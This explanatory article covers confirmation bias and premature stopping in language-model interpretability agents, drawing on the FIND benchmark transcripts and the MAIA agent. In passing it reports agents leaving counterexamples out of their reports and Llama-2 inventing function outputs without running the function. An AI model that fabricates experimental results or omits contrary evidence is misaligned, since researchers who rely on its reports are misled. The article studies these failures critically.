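# Confirmation bias and premature stopping in language-model agents that test hypotheses about neural networks

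## How agents test hypotheses about a network, and when a test can refute one

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. Its designers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the network ends up following, and nobody can read those rules directly from the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these rules. For a long time people did this by hand, one small part of a network at a time. Since about 2023 researchers have also used language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. The model gets access to a part of another network, runs experiments on it and describes in plain words what the part does. A language model in this role is an interpretability agent.

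Such an agent works much like an experimental scientist, and it can make mistakes that psychologists have long described in people. It may settle on an early guess and then run only experiments that the guess is bound to pass, or explain away a result that does not fit. Confirmation bias means favouring a held hypothesis when choosing tests or interpreting their results. Premature stopping means reporting a conclusion while a plausible rival hypothesis still fits all the results. The two often occur together, but an agent can show one without the other, and a wrong answer does not by itself prove that either occurred.

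### Components and explanations

The part of a network under study is called a component. The simplest kind is a neuron, which outputs one number, its activation, for every input. When the activation is high, the neuron "fires". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron in a language model whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" comes up and close to zero otherwise. They also require a causal link, meaning that raising or lowering the activation should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Another kind of component is an attention head, which moves information from one position in a text to another. A third is a feature, a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to one concept and is often a direction in the space of their joint activations. Researchers turned to features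 because many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

Explaining a component here means saying which inputs it responds to. Let R, the true rule, be the set of inputs the component responds to, and let H, the hypothesis, be the set the agent believes it responds to. The explanation is correct when H and R are the same set. Such an explanation need not fully describe the component's internal mechanism, a point Barez and colleagues make about agents that only supply inputs and observe outputs. They still consider these descriptions valuable if people can use them to predict responses to untested inputs.

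Suppose an agent is studying a hypothetical neuron in a network that processes photographs. The neuron fires when the agent shows it a Labrador, but not a teapot or a bridge. The agent writes down the hypothesis H, that the neuron responds to dogs. H may be correct, but the three photographs would also fit a neuron that responds to mammals in general, or only to dogs outdoors.

### The agent's loop

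Automated labelling of components somewhat predates the agents. In the classical pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, one model reads text excerpts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on fresh text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first model does not choose the excerpts or the fresh text.

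An interpretability agent chooses its own evidence. In *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions that stand in for network components, a language model could run a function on any inputs it liked and was asked to work out what the function does. The agent starts with a few exploratory inputs and forms a hypothesis from the responses. It tests the hypothesis on new inputs, keeps or revises it, and repeats the process until it writes its description, which ends the run. The prompts encouraged many tests and a wide range of inputs, but the agent decided when it had enough evidence. Later agents can use more tools, such as classifiers trained to detect a given piece of information in a network's activations, but the loop has stayed much the same.

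An agent's hypothesis can bias which tests it chooses. For example, an agent that thinks a neuron detects dogs might test it on a poodle, a beagle and a husky, but never on a cat. If the neuron also responds to cats, the log will contain no evidence of it.

Confirmation bias can also distort how an agent interprets results. The agent may show the network a cat and see the neuron fire, but then explain this away by saying the cat has dog-like ears, or leave the activation out of its report. The cat is a counterexample, a result that contradicts H, whether or not the agent notices. This failure is easier to catch than a skewed choice of tests, because anyone can compare the log with the report.

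Confirmation bias can also distort the decision to stop. An agent may choose sensible tests and read them correctly, but still conclude after three photographs that a unit responds to dogs, without testing whether it responds to mammals in general. A tight budget would produce the same log, so stopping early is evidence of bias only if the agent could have continued.

Psychologists have also used "confirmation bias" for quite different things, as Klayman and Ha (1987) observed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Some researchers meant that people discredit or reinterpret information that counts against their view, while others meant that people run tests that are unlikely to give an unwelcome result. A remedy for one of these habits may not fix the other. If an agent tests a hypothesis about dogs using only photographs of dogs, reading every number carefully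 won't correct that.

### Why experimenters plant the answer

There is no verified explanation of a real neuron to check an agent's hypothesis against. A human expert may disagree with the agent, but the expert can be wrong too. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which careful human researchers kept revising one another's explanations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account in 2023 of how small networks learn a family of algebraic operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader framework that covered both. Even after extensive reverse engineering, several explanations can fit every observation made so far.

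Experimenters avoid this problem by building a function or behaviour themselves, so that they know the ground truth. They hide what they built from the agent, then compare the agent's report with it. If they made a neuron respond to mammals and the report says "dogs", the report is wrong, and no expert has to judge it.

A reader can use a log to check whether the agent excluded a rival hypothesis, but only if the reader thinks of that rival. From a log of ten dog photographs, a reader can see that the agent never excluded "mammals". But a polysemantic neuron might respond to both dogs and clocks, and few readers of that log would ask about clocks. With the planted answer, the reader knows which rival matters.

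Checking only whether an agent's answer matches the planted rule would miss some premature stops. Suppose the planted rule R is "dogs" and the agent reports "dogs" after testing ten dog photographs. The report is correct, but the agent would have given the same one if R had been "mammals". Success rates therefore undercount premature stopping, and measuring it requires both the planted rule and the record of tests. Planted functions may also be tidier than anything training produces, so failure rates on real neurons could be higher or lower.

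### Five relations between hypothesis and rule

A positive test is an input that should trigger the component if H is right, such as any picture of a dog when H is "dogs". A negative test is an input that should not trigger it, such as a picture of a cat or a teapot. Klayman and Ha showed that which kind of test can refute H depends on how H relates to R, so positive tests should not be equated with seeking confirmation, or negative tests with seeking refutation. They distinguished five cases. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a benchmark in which language models guess hidden categories, restates these cases in the notation of H and R. Below, they are applied to the neuron, with H fixed as "dogs" and no errors in the readings.

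| How H stands to R | R in the example | Can a positive test (a dog) refute H? | Can a negative test (no dog) refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | dogs | No | No |
| H too narrow | mammals | No: every dog fires | Yes: a cat fires |
| H too broad | dogs outdoors | Yes: an indoor dog stays silent | No: everything without a dog stays silent |
| Partial overlap | mammals outdoors | Yes: an indoor dog stays silent | Yes: a horse in a field fires |
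| Disjoint | cats | Yes: every dog stays silent | Yes: a cat fires |

If R is "mammals", no dog image can refute the hypothesis "dogs", because the neuron responds to all of them. If R is "dogs outdoors", one image of a dog on a sofa refutes the hypothesis, but images of cats or teapots can't. The disjoint case, where the neuron responds to no dogs, rarely arises once the agent has seen a dog image activate the neuron.

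An agent that runs only positive tests gets the same log when H is correct (first row) as when H is too narrow (second row). In both situations, every input is a dog and every result is "fires". More positive tests can't distinguish the two, so the number of confirmations is a poor guide to when to stop. Wason's 1960 number-guessing experiment, the source of much of the psychology of confirmation bias, deliberately put people in the second situation.

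A "yes" in the table means only that some test of that kind can refute H. If H is "dogs" and R is "mammals", a bridge is a negative test that cannot refute H, because the neuron stays silent, as H predicts. The cat is useful because it resembles a dog but isn't one. Such an input is called a hard negative. Klayman and Ha similarly note that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing inputs that H predicts will get no response, or testing the inputs most likely to prove H wrong. Advice to look for falsification, associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, concerns the second meaning, but experiments on people have mostly counted tests of the first kind.

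### What ten dogs and one cat are worth

In practice, readings can be wrong. A generated photograph may not show what the agent asked for, or the neuron may react to something in the background. Suppose that each reading has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that two rival hypotheses, "dogs" and "mammals", each start with a probability of 50%.

Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds between the rival hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. The neuron has a 95% chance of firing on a dog image under both "dogs" and "mammals", so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the odds stay at 50:50 even after it fires on ten dog images. If the agent then shows a cat and the neuron fires, that result had a probability of 95% under "mammals" but only 5% under "dogs". The ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the odds become 19 to 1 in favor of "mammals", which now has a probability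 of 95%.

If the neuron had stayed silent when shown the cat, the same calculation would have put "dogs" at 95%. Bertolazzi and colleagues class that outcome as inconclusive, and strictly it is, because it is consistent with "dogs" but doesn't prove it. It is still strong evidence for "dogs" over a specific rival hypothesis. The cat was worth showing whatever the result, because the two hypotheses predicted different responses to it.

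Klayman and Ha measure a test's worth by the expected change in belief, which equals 2 × (z − e) × p. Here z is the chance that H's prediction will fail on this test, e is the chance that it would fail through error if H were correct, and p is the current belief in H. For the cat, z is 50%, e is 5% and p is 50%, so the expected change is 2 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points. For one more dog, z and e are both 5%, so the expected change is zero.

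The ten dogs were not worthless, though. They bear on other rivals. Set "dogs" against "dogs outdoors" at even odds, and one indoor dog that stays silent moves "dogs outdoors" to 95%. That is a positive test doing the work of refutation. If five different indoor dogs all fire instead, and their errors are independent, "dogs outdoors" falls below one in two million. An agent can in this way pile up overwhelming evidence against one rival and none at all against another. (Ten dogs photographed in parks would settle neither question.)

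Error also affects how an agent should respond to a counterexample. Suppose the agent has good prior reason to favour "dogs" and gives "mammals" only 1%. If the neuron fires on a photograph of a cat, the probability of "mammals" rises to about 16%, so the agent may reasonably keep "dogs" as its best guess. If the neuron fires on a second, different cat, the probability rises to 78%, and a third brings it to nearly 99%. Setting aside one unexpected result is therefore weak evidence of bias. Setting it aside without testing another cat is hard to defend, because one more photograph takes so little effort.

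### When positive testing is the better bet

The two-rival calculation overstates the value of testing the cat, because it assumes that the agent has already thought of "mammals". An agent with no specific rival in mind needs the kind of test that is more likely to give an unexpected result. Klayman and Ha found that this is the positive test under common conditions.

Their argument depends on the sizes of the two sets. Suppose that H and R each contain 2% of all images, and that half of the images in each set are also in the other. Half of the images in H then lie outside R, so a randomly chosen positive test has a 50% chance of refuting H. A random negative test has only about a 1% chance, because the images in R that H misses make up 1% of all images and the agent has to find them among the 98% outside H. The positive test is therefore 49 times as likely to refute H. In general, when the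 two sets are equal in size and each covers a share p of the inputs, a positive test is (1 − p) / p times as likely to refute H as a negative one, and this ratio grows as the phenomenon gets rarer. Many components respond to a small fraction of possible inputs, and for them a preference for positive tests is a sound default. A log that consists mostly of positive tests is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent has confirmation bias.

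The default holds when H is about the right size or somewhat too large, but the guarantee no longer holds when H is too small. If H lies wholly inside R, a positive test cannot refute it. This matters because an agent that starts from a few similar images can easily describe them too specifically, and so make H too small.

Random negative tests are then a slow remedy. If dogs make up 1% of images and mammals 5%, a random image without a dog has a 4% chance of showing some other mammal, and ten such images have only about a one-in-three chance of including any. The agent does much better if it considers what is similar to a dog and tests an image of a cat. But for the neuron that responds to dogs and clocks, these hard negatives would miss the response to clocks, because clocks aren't similar to dogs.

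Another kind of test, which Klayman and Ha call a positive target test, starts from an input known to have the property and checks whether it fits H. For the neuron, this means taking an image known to activate it and checking whether the image shows a dog. With the same percentages, four out of five images that activate the neuron show no dog, so a single random draw from them refutes "dogs" 80% of the time. This test could also find the clocks. Interpretability researchers can often supply such images by running a large collection through the network and recording the activations. However, they tend to keep the images with the strongest responses, which are not a random sample. If the neuron fires hardest for dogs and more weakly for other mammals, the images they keep may show only dogs.

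The right mix of positive and negative tests also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Positive tests can reveal where H predicts a response that doesn't occur, while negative tests can reveal responses that H didn't predict. Someone who plans to disable a component because it appears to encode one dangerous topic needs to know what else it responds to, and so should run more negative tests than the argument from size implies.

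### Other routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose an agent reports that a neuron responds to dogs, when it responds to mammals in general. Confirmation bias could produce this error, but so could several other causes, and researchers doing a case study have to rule those out before attributing the error to bias.

The agent may have searched too narrowly. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that this limited their agents, which tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". Those words reveal nothing about a function that responds only to, say, arachnids, so the agent fails before it has formed a hypothesis to favour. Supplying a few relevant examples at the start should fix a narrow search, but an agent attached to its first idea might well use them to form that idea sooner.

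Weak tools can also keep an agent from refuting a hypothesis. If its image generator cannot draw a convincing dog indoors, the agent cannot run the test that would refute "dogs", and its log will look as if it avoided the test even though its reasoning was not at fault. Better tools do not always help. Barez and colleagues report a finding that interpretability agents get no clear gain from current tools for looking inside a network, including models trained to describe another model's internal states in words.

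Misread numbers are harder to distinguish from bias, because both produce a report that contradicts the log. In one run that Schwettmann and colleagues published, the agent reported that a function dropped steeply between −6 and 0, although in its own readings the output was still 8.05 at an input of 5 and fell to 0.76 by 8. No earlier hypothesis favoured the wrong interval, so this looks like a slip. With bias, errors over many readings would tend to favour what the agent already believed.

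Finally, the agent may be recalling a published answer. Language models train on much of the published literature, including papers about well-known networks and their components, so an agent that recognises the network could repeat the published label and run experiments that have no effect on its answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided Wason's number task because of a related concern, that language models had very probably seen it in training. They did not show that any model recites the answer. But where recall is possible, a correct explanation is little evidence of how well the agent tests hypotheses, and a wrong one may repeat an error in the literature.

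## The FIND benchmark: agents describing functions whose code is known

Before FIND, researchers had only small tests for language models that explain network components. Schwettmann and colleagues cite one with 19 artificial neurons and another with 54 planted topics. Their benchmark, FIND, has 2,275 functions that stand in for network components, and the experimenters know the code or instruction behind each one. The best agent they tested used the 2023 version of GPT-4, so its success rates are a poor guide to current models. FIND is still worth studying because Schwettmann and colleagues published complete dialogues, so readers can check the agent's reasoning against the known answer.

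### The planted functions

A thousand of the functions turn one number into another, for instance by a linear or sine function. Some add random noise, and some return meaningless values on part of the number line. Another thousand change text, for example by reversing a word or swapping one letter for another, and most of these combine several such operations. Two hundred imitate neurons, of which 140 respond to a single concept, such as chess or arachnids, and 60 respond to either of two concepts. The remaining 75 look up facts, such as a country's capital. Fifty of those contain an exception, so a function might give the right capital for every country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined".

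The concept and fact functions run on Vicuna-13B, a small open language model. For a concept function, Vicuna gets a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The function returns the probability that Vicuna assigns to the answer 1. This probability averaged 0.85 for words that people had listed as examples of the concept and 0.08 for words listed for other concepts.

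The agent sees only the outputs for the inputs it chooses. In the prompts, it is told that a function may respond to more than one concept, or may depart from its general rule for some inputs. It is also asked for "a good simple description" that explains most of the function's behaviour. An agent that leaves out a small anomaly may therefore be following instructions rather than showing bias.

No GPT-4 dialogue exceeded the model's limit of 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the agent could usually have tested more inputs before it wrote its description.

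### Pass marks and run lengths

For number functions, the agent writes code, and the experimenters compare its outputs with the true function's outputs for inputs between −128 and 128. The code passes if its mean squared error is less than a tenth of the mean square of the true function. For text functions, the agent's code has to reproduce the true function's outputs for test strings exactly.

To score descriptions written in words, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna to read the agent's description and pick which of three examples belongs to the function. The other two examples come from other functions, so guessing gives a score of 0.33. The model answers ten such questions per function. People who did the same task on a sample of functions gave similar scores (correlation about 0.9). The researchers preferred this method to asking GPT-4 to grade descriptions directly,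 because GPT-4 treated "road transportation" and "transportation" as the same answer.

On these measures, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues do not explain how they averaged that figure over the different kinds of function. The method matters because GPT-4's success rates ranged from 0.23, for its code on the text functions, to 0.82, for its descriptions of the same functions in words.

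The runs were short. Counting each round of inputs and outputs as one exchange, GPT-4 averaged 4.1 exchanges per function and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.1. Two versions of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, averaged 1.4 each. Llama-2 often invented outputs without running the function, which is a different fault from stopping too soon on real evidence. In one run on a function for journalism, it made up scores of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car", then concluded that the function picks out physical objects.

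The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much evidence an agent has gathered, because one exchange can hold many inputs. GPT-4 tried 25 words in four exchanges in one published transcript and 112 numbers in three exchanges in the other. But having few exchanges does limit revision, since an agent with four exchanges has only three chances to design a new batch of tests based on earlier results.

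### The train in the "road transport" transcript

The planted concept in the first transcript is "road transport". GPT-4 began with six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. Its second batch was mostly emotions but included "bicycle", which scored 0.41, and "airplane", which scored 0.001. GPT-4 guessed that the function responds to transport and tried eight more words. "Bus" scored 0.98, "boat" 0.0004 and "train" 0.13.

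The agent then narrowed its guess to ground transportation and ran one last batch. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter" and "submarine" each scored about 0.001. The batch also included "spaceship". The agent reported that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles.

Much of this is good practice. The agent gave up the "transport" hypothesis because the boat and the airplane counted against it, and it ran negative tests of the new one. But the new hypothesis was too broad, and negative tests cannot expose that kind of error (see the earlier table of relations between H and R). For example, a helicopter gets a low score whether the rule is "ground transportation" or "road transport".

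Testing a ground vehicle that doesn't use roads could distinguish the two, and the agent had already tested a train. A train is as clearly ground transportation as a bus, but it scored less than a seventh as much. The final description lists cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters as high-scoring examples and helicopters, submarines and spaceships as low-scoring ones, but doesn't mention trains.

Schwettmann and colleagues do not discuss the train, and calling it a neglected counterexample goes beyond their account. The agent may instead have counted the train as a weak match, since its score was about seventy times the highest score of any word unrelated to vehicles, or treated it as a detail that a simple description could omit.

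Neither defence justifies stopping there. "Road transport" fitted the 25 scores at least as well as the agent's answer did, and one more batch with a locomotive, a subway and a monorail would probably have distinguished the two hypotheses. The agent stopped prematurely, however one interprets the train's score, because a plausible rival still fitted the results.

The agent also had little evidence against a second concept, though the prompt had warned that there might be one. Fourteen of its 25 words had nothing to do with vehicles, and all fourteen scored below 0.002. But fourteen words can cover only a few of the other concepts a function could respond to, and the log would look the same if this function had also responded to chess.

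The agent's answer, "ground transportation vehicles", would very likely have passed the judge, because it is enough to tell a word about roads from a word about skiing or Greek mythology. The difference between ground and road would matter mainly when one of the wrong options was about railways, and rail transport is only one of the 140 concepts. Gordon (2024) also loses the distinction in the MIT article *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, which gives the planted concept itself as "ground transportation".

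### A steep drop in the wrong place

In the second transcript, the numeric function is f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2. Its graph is a smooth step that falls steeply around x = 5.7, from about 9.7 to about 0.7. GPT-4 tried five widely spaced numbers and then six more, and saw 9.7 at −50 and 0.7 at 50. To find the drop, it then tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7.

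The agent nevertheless placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its final code returns 0.7 for every input above 0, including x = 5 and x = 6, where the agent had just received 8.05 and 3.81. The first batch had already ruled this answer out, because f(0) was still 9.7. The code's output differs from the function's by more than 2 at every integer from −3 to 6.

These outputs are counterexamples, but the agent had no earlier hypothesis about that interval to defend, so the error looks more like a slip than bias. The agent may have lost its place in a list of 101 number pairs.

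The prompt may also have contributed. It asks whether the function behaves unexpectedly on some interval, and what the interval's bounds are. The agent reported the slope of the step as unexpected behaviour, although the slope is an ordinary part of this function. A model that expects to report such an interval may do so even when there isn't one. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the explanation as not fully accurate and do not give a cause.

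More experiments would not have helped much, because the log already contained the numbers needed for a good answer. The agent could have run its code on inputs it had already tested and compared the results. Instead, it ended by saying that the approximation could be refined further.

This code would also have passed. Its normalised error over the whole range from −128 to 128 is about 0.04, well below the limit of 0.1, because the code is right almost everywhere. For this function, an agent could place a sharp drop about 15 units too far to the left and still pass. So the 48% failure rate probably leaves out many mistakes like the ones in these two transcripts.

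### How many inputs it takes to find an exception

In almost every run on a fact function with an exception, the agent missed the exception and described the plain rule, even though the prompt had explicitly asked whether the rule failed anywhere. Schwettmann and colleagues think limited sampling was the likely cause.

Take a function that gives the capital of every country except those in South America. Twelve of the 193 member states of the United Nations are in South America. If an agent picks 10 different countries at random, the probability that it misses the exception is

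(181/193) × (180/192) × … × (172/184) ≈ 0.52.

The agent would need about 42 random countries to bring this below 5%. It could instead pick one country from each inhabited continent, which takes only six or seven inputs and is sure to include South America. That works only if the agent thinks to divide the countries by continent. FIND also includes exceptions for names that begin with a certain letter, and testing for those requires dividing the names by first letter.

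In FIND's numeric functions, the shortest corrupted interval, where the function returns meaningless values, has length 5 in a range of width 256. A random point has a 5/256 chance of landing in it, so an agent needs about 152 random points for a 95% chance of at least one hit. An even grid of about 52 points, spaced no more than 5 apart, guarantees a hit.

The agent in the tanh transcript used 112 inputs, more than twice that number, but most were between −50 and 50, and none were between −100 and −50 or between 50 and 100. In FIND, corrupted intervals of fixed length start between −100 and 100, so an interval of length 5 would fall entirely within one of these gaps about 45% of the time. This function had no corrupted interval, but the agent could not have ruled one out from its tests.

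Limited sampling is a good explanation for why agents miss the South America exception, but it explains some of the other misses less well. One function fails for politicians who are men and another for politicians who are women. Another pair of functions splits books at the year 1900 in the same way. In each pair, at least one exception must cover half or more of the possible inputs. If an exception covers half the inputs, five random inputs would miss it only about 3% of the time. Agents do not choose names at random, but an agent that starts with famous politicians should soon try a man.

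If agents did miss nearly all fifty exceptions, some probably received "undefined" as an output and left it out of their reports, perhaps because they took it for a gap in Vicuna's knowledge. That would be closer to explaining away a counterexample than to sampling too little. Vicuna may also have sometimes failed to apply the exception, leaving the agent nothing to find. Its accuracy on the fact functions averaged 91%, but Schwettmann and colleagues do not give separate figures for inputs that fall under an exception. The dialogues they released could show which happened.

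An agent that misses an exception loses few points, because only two of the judge's ten questions concern it. If the agent describes the rest of the rule perfectly and the judge has to guess on those two questions, the expected score is about 0.87. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without.

### Narrow search as a rival explanation

Schwettmann and colleagues attribute much of the agents' trouble to a narrow search. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they gave the model ten inputs for each function, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In one condition, the model had to write its description using only the outputs for those ten inputs. In another, it could also run its own experiments. The scores below are for descriptions in words.

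| Evidence available | Concepts, GPT-3.5 | Concepts, GPT-4 | Facts, GPT-3.5 | Facts, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own experiments | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Only the ten examples | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| The ten examples, then experiments | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

On concepts, the examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 0.89. These scores understate the improvement because guessing alone gives 0.33. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't reveal the answer, GPT-4's descriptions revealed it for about a third of the questions without the examples and about five-sixths with them.

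The examples also nearly closed the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on concepts, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.88 when it had both examples and experiments. This suggests that much of GPT-4's original advantage came from finding words that trigger the function, which happens before the agent has a hypothesis to favour.

Letting GPT-4 run experiments after it saw the examples did not measurably improve its score on concepts, but raised its score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92. The agent's experiments could therefore be useful, but its score on concepts seems to have come mostly from the two related words.

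This evidence supports the narrow-search explanation but does not rule out confirmation bias, because relevant examples would also improve the first guess of an agent that sticks to its first guess. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the two lead researchers, told Gordon that the agents' initial exploratory data might be limiting their performance, which fits both explanations.

A sharper experiment would give the agent examples that trigger the function but suggest too narrow a concept. For the arachnid function, the experimenters could supply two kinds of spider and see whether the agent ever tries a scorpion. An agent whose only problem was finding a triggering word should then identify arachnids, while one that stuck to its first idea would report "spiders". Schwettmann and colleagues did not run this comparison.

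A narrow search also cannot explain everything in the two transcripts. In both cases, the GPT-4 agent had found the right region and had received outputs that contradicted its final answer. It should have followed up the low score for "train" in the "road transport" case, and it only needed to reread its results for the tanh function.

### Later experiments with hidden functions

No published work appears to have run FIND with models from 2025 or 2026. Other researchers have kept the basic design, in which a model probes a hidden system and tries to work out its rule. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored zero on seven of the nine hard systems in one group of tasks. A score of zero could mean either that the model searched badly or that it misread what it found.

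Scoring has changed a little. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) scored a model's description of a hidden program, formal language or equation, and also its predictions of the outputs for inputs it had not seen. Predictions can expose an error that a vague description hides, but only if the test includes inputs where the error shows. For equations, the test used 20 random inputs. If 20 inputs were drawn uniformly from FIND's range, there would be about a 45% chance that none fell in the ten-unit stretch where the tanh agent was badly wrong.

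*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) uses a set-up close to FIND's. A model tries inputs on a Python function and decides when it is ready to describe the function. The paper compares three wordings of each prompt and finds that wording affected description scores much less than the choice of model did. But all three wordings had the same meaning, so the result doesn't settle whether asking for a simple description, as FIND does, makes agents stop sooner.

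*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on narrow search, from a different task. Models looked for the best of many candidates using noisy measurements, and three of the models remeasured the same candidates too much. The researchers considered several explanations, such as that the models might have lost track of earlier readings, or might have had trouble naming new candidates, since the experiment rejected most of the new names they tried. To test the second explanation, the researchers offered a menu of ten candidates that the model had not yet measured. The menu seems to have helped, mainly by leading the models to better candidates, much as the supplied examples did in FIND.

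Some repetition is reasonable when measurements are noisy, and choosing the best candidate differs from testing an explanation. But the experiment separates how widely a model searches from how well it uses the results. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured too few candidates but chose well among those they measured, while Gemini 3.1 Pro searched more widely but chose poorly.

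## MAIA: an agent that experiments on vision neurons

The FIND agents could only send words and numbers to functions that imitated network components. In 2024, several of the same researchers built MAIA, an agent that studies real neurons in image-processing networks, and reported that it sometimes shows confirmation bias (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and experiments by writing short Python programs that call a set of tools.

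### From top images to a label

MAIA usually begins with a tool that runs the neuron on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and returns the 15 with the highest activations. The tool darkens each photograph except for the region that excited the neuron. MAIA can also generate new images from written prompts with the image generator Stable Diffusion, or edit them with Instruct-Pix2Pix. For every image it tests, it gets back the neuron's activation and a copy of the image highlighted in the same way.

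*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news release from MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, describes one investigation. The images that most activated the neuron showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers and designed separate tests for each. When it added a bow tie to an image of a face, the activation rose. The chin was there before and after the edit, so it can't explain the rise. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA putting a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the response depends on the wearer.

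This is much better than showing the neuron ten images of dogs, because MAIA started with rival hypotheses and an edit that changes one thing can distinguish between them. The bow-tie edit doesn't show whether the neuron would also respond to a scarf or a ribbon, but MAIA could test those in the same way.

A run ends when MAIA writes a description of the neuron and a short label. The prompt instructs it to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only when several experiments have made it confident. MAIA itself decides when it has met these conditions.

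### Synthetic neurons with a known answer

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons, following the approach of FIND. Each uses a detector to find objects that match a phrase and a second model to trace their outlines. If the experimenters enter "tail", the neuron highlights any tail in an image and returns the detector's confidence as its activation. Some neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two concepts, such as dogs or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

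The hypothesis "dogs" is too narrow for the neuron that responds to dogs or instruments, and too broad for the neuron that responds to dogs only when there is a leash. An agent needs negative tests (images without dogs) to detect the first error and positive tests (images with dogs) to detect the second.

Crowdworkers saw the planted label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. In 73% of trials, they preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an earlier model that captions the images that most activate a neuron, without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also used MAIA's tools to label a quarter of the synthetic neurons. Crowdworkers preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials, and preferred MAIA's descriptions to the researchers' in 53%.

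The 53% is best treated as a tie. A quarter of 85 neurons is about 21, and with ten judges for each, chance alone could move the result by about 7 percentage points either way. (The paper's stated margin of 0.1 points looks far too small.)

These scores only compare descriptions with each other, so they don't measure how many of MAIA's were correct. Rott Shaham and colleagues give an example in which the planted concept is "tail" and the choices are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Most people would pick the first, although "fluffy" makes it too narrow. The researchers could have used the synthetic neurons to count how often MAIA's labels were too narrow, but they did not publish such a count.

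### Two tests on real neurons

Real neurons have no planted answer, so the researchers tested whether a label predicts activations. They took 100 neurons from each of three networks. For each label from MILAN, MAIA and the human experts, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should excite the neuron and seven neutral ones. A second copy of GPT-4 then matched every label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. If a label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on images from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on images from the worst-fitting ones.

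This test would miss many labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all masks and the label is "Venetian masks". Seven images of Venetian masks will excite it, and neutral images such as a red bus will not. Half of the 42 prompts are neutral, so the seven worst fits will rarely include another kind of mask.

Another experiment, in the appendix, has a better chance of exposing such a label. Crowdworkers read a label and tried to pick which of four sets of ImageNet photographs strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The photographs were selected based on the neuron's responses, as in the positive target tests that Klayman and Ha describe. The label "Venetian masks" would help less if the correct set contained gas masks and hockey masks.

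| Network | Mean activation on best-fitting images: MILAN / MAIA / experts | Correct choices by crowdworkers: MILAN / MAIA / experts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 3.50 / 4.15 | 66% / 79% / 85% |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 3.41 / 3.29 | 57% / 65% / 70% |
| DINO | 1.03 / 1.93 / 1.97 | 48% / 67% / 81% |

MAIA does better than MILAN in every comparison. It does about as well as the experts on activations for CLIP and DINO, but the crowdworkers did better with the experts' labels for all three networks. That gap is 14 points for DINO, although the activations are almost the same. Labels that are either too narrow or too vague could produce this pattern. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the averages in the activation column may not cover the same neurons.

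### The underwater image

Rott Shaham and colleagues mention confirmation bias in four places but give an example only in the appendix. In the introduction, they write that MAIA needs "human steering" to avoid this bias and to avoid drawing conclusions from small samples. When they describe the tools, they present a separate image describer as a way to limit the bias. In the impact statement, they list it among the mistakes a human supervisor has to catch, and warn that MAIA's failure to find something is not evidence that it isn't there.

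According to the appendix, MAIA sometimes generates an image that activates the neuron more than any of the top dataset images do. It may then stop experimenting and label the neuron as responding specifically to what that one image shows. In the published example, the image showed an underwater scene, and MAIA gave an overly specific description without testing further.

MAIA clearly stopped too early in the underwater example, since it could have generated the same subject on land. It is less clear whether this was also confirmation bias, because MAIA let its latest image outweigh 15 earlier ones rather than protecting an early hypothesis. If any of those earlier images showed the neuron responding strongly above water, they already counted against the label. MIT CSAIL distinguishes two faults in MAIA, which sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis and sometimes overfits to one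 experiment and concludes too early. The underwater example illustrates the overfitting.

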